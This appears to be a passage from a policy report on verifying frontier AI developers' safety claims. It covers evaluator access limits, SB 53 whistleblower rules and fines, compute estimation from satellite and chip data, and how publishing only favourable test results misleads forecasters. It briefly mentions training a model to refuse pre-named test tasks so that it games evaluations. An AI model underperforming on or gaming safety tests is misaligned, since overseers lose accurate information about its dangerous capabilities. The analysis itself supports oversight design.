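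Evaluators who work inside a lab can test its models and read its logs, so they may find problems that the company missed. How much they find depends on what the company lets them examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to records covering 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Their report was valuable evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it was of little use for judging OpenAI's conduct. METR accepted similar limits, including redactions, for its Frontier Risk Report on four companies.

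A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the scope of an investigation itself, but it would also have to make sure the company acts on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 outside evaluations of frontier models published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, so a forecaster who reads that a model had a dangerous flaw can't tell whether it still does.

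### Whistleblowers and fines

If a company hides a test result, the people who ran the test know about it. According to Latham & Watkins, SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, who can sue and recover their legal fees if they suffer retaliation. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An analysis for the California Legislature lists contractors among those who lost protection.

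The chance that someone reports a hidden result depends heavily on how many people know about it and feel safe enough to consider reporting it. If ten people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If only three of them feel safe enough to consider it, the chance falls to 14%. Whistleblowers also can't reveal a danger that nobody at the company has noticed, or the results of a test that the company decided not to run.

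The California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public-records requests, along with companies' reports on incidents and internal use. A tip can therefore start an investigation that forecasters never hear about.

Fines for false statements work only if someone discovers the falsehood. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the maximum fine is $1 million. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts, including Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the penalties relatively weak. In an earlier example, a dangerous result cost the developer $200 million in delays. If the chance of discovery were one in five, the fine would have to be $1 billion to offset the savings from lying. If the chance rose to four in five, $250 million would be enough.

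### Counting the chips

Outsiders can roughly check a company's compute figures without its help. Satellite images show how large a data centre is, how much cooling equipment it has and whether construction has finished. Grid connections and permits for gas turbines indicate how much power it can draw. Chip sales give an upper limit on the total amount of computing equipment and sometimes show who bought it.

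Suppose these sources suggest that a developer has one 300-megawatt site. Under the earlier assumptions about recent chips, the site could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the developer claimed to have used 2 × 10²⁷ operations in a quarter, either the claim would be wrong or the developer would have another site.

A claim to have used 10²⁶ operations could be true, but the estimate couldn't confirm it, because a training run looks the same from above as experiments or work for customers. Sales figures have a similar weakness because many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. These methods work well for finding a large hidden cluster but poorly for learning how a developer uses a known one. A regulator needs the company's own job records or someone inside the building to learn that.

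### Ten tests and three results

A report can also mislead people without containing any false statements. The invented interim test used earlier is positive for 75% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones. Suppose the developer runs ten different tests, each with that accuracy, and publishes only three results. If at least three tests are negative, it publishes three of those and doesn't mention the other seven.

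A dangerous model will produce at least three negatives out of ten 47% of the time, and a safe one will almost always do so. A reader who thinks there were only three tests will be badly misled:

| How the developer chose the three tests | Dangerous models that get a clean report | Safe models that get a clean report | Correct forecast after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named them before seeing any results | 1.6% | 61% | 0.6% |
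| Picked the best three of ten | 47% | almost 100% | 10% |

The forecast before testing was 18% in both cases. The clean report looks the same either way, so a reader who doesn't know about the other seven tests will put the danger at 0.6% when it is about 10%. Real tests overlap, which makes the numbers less extreme, but the developer still gains by choosing which test to report after seeing the results.

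Naming the tests in advance prevents the developer from picking only those that make the model look good, because it has to choose them before seeing the results. It can still run other tests, and should report any with worrying results, but it can't use them to replace a named test that went badly.

The commitment should name the test and also state the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools the model gets, which snapshot the developer will test, whether the safeguards are on, and what counts as a success. Otherwise the developer can make these choices later and present them as details of method, even though they can change the result. For example, a model that breaks into a network in 10% of attempts will usually fail if the developer tries once, but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

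Naming exact tasks too early could let a developer train its model to refuse them. The answers could also leak into the training data and make the model look more capable than it is. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

One solution is to publish the skill being tested, the scoring rules and the number of tasks, while an outside tester keeps the tasks secret. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. After the test, anyone who gets the files can use the code to confirm that they haven't changed since it was published.

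### When every model passes

A named test is useful only while it distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose that two years later, models have improved so much that the same hacking test is positive for 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a positive result would have fallen from 5 to 1.1, so a positive result would raise an 18% forecast to just under 20%. The developer could keep its promise every quarter while giving outsiders almost no information about whether its models are dangerous.

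If the developer could replace old tests whenever it liked, it could drop a test just as the results became alarming, which would bring back selective reporting. The schedule should therefore include a rule for replacing tests, for example that the developer adds a harder test once any model succeeds in 80% of attempts at the current one. The developer should then run both tests on the same models for at least two reports, so that forecasters can connect the old trend to the new one.

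Someone also has to start building a harder test long before the current one stops working. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated network, and GPT-6 Astra beat it at the first opportunity. If a regulator commissions a new test only after the old one stops working, a similar delay could leave it without a useful measurement for two quarterly reports.
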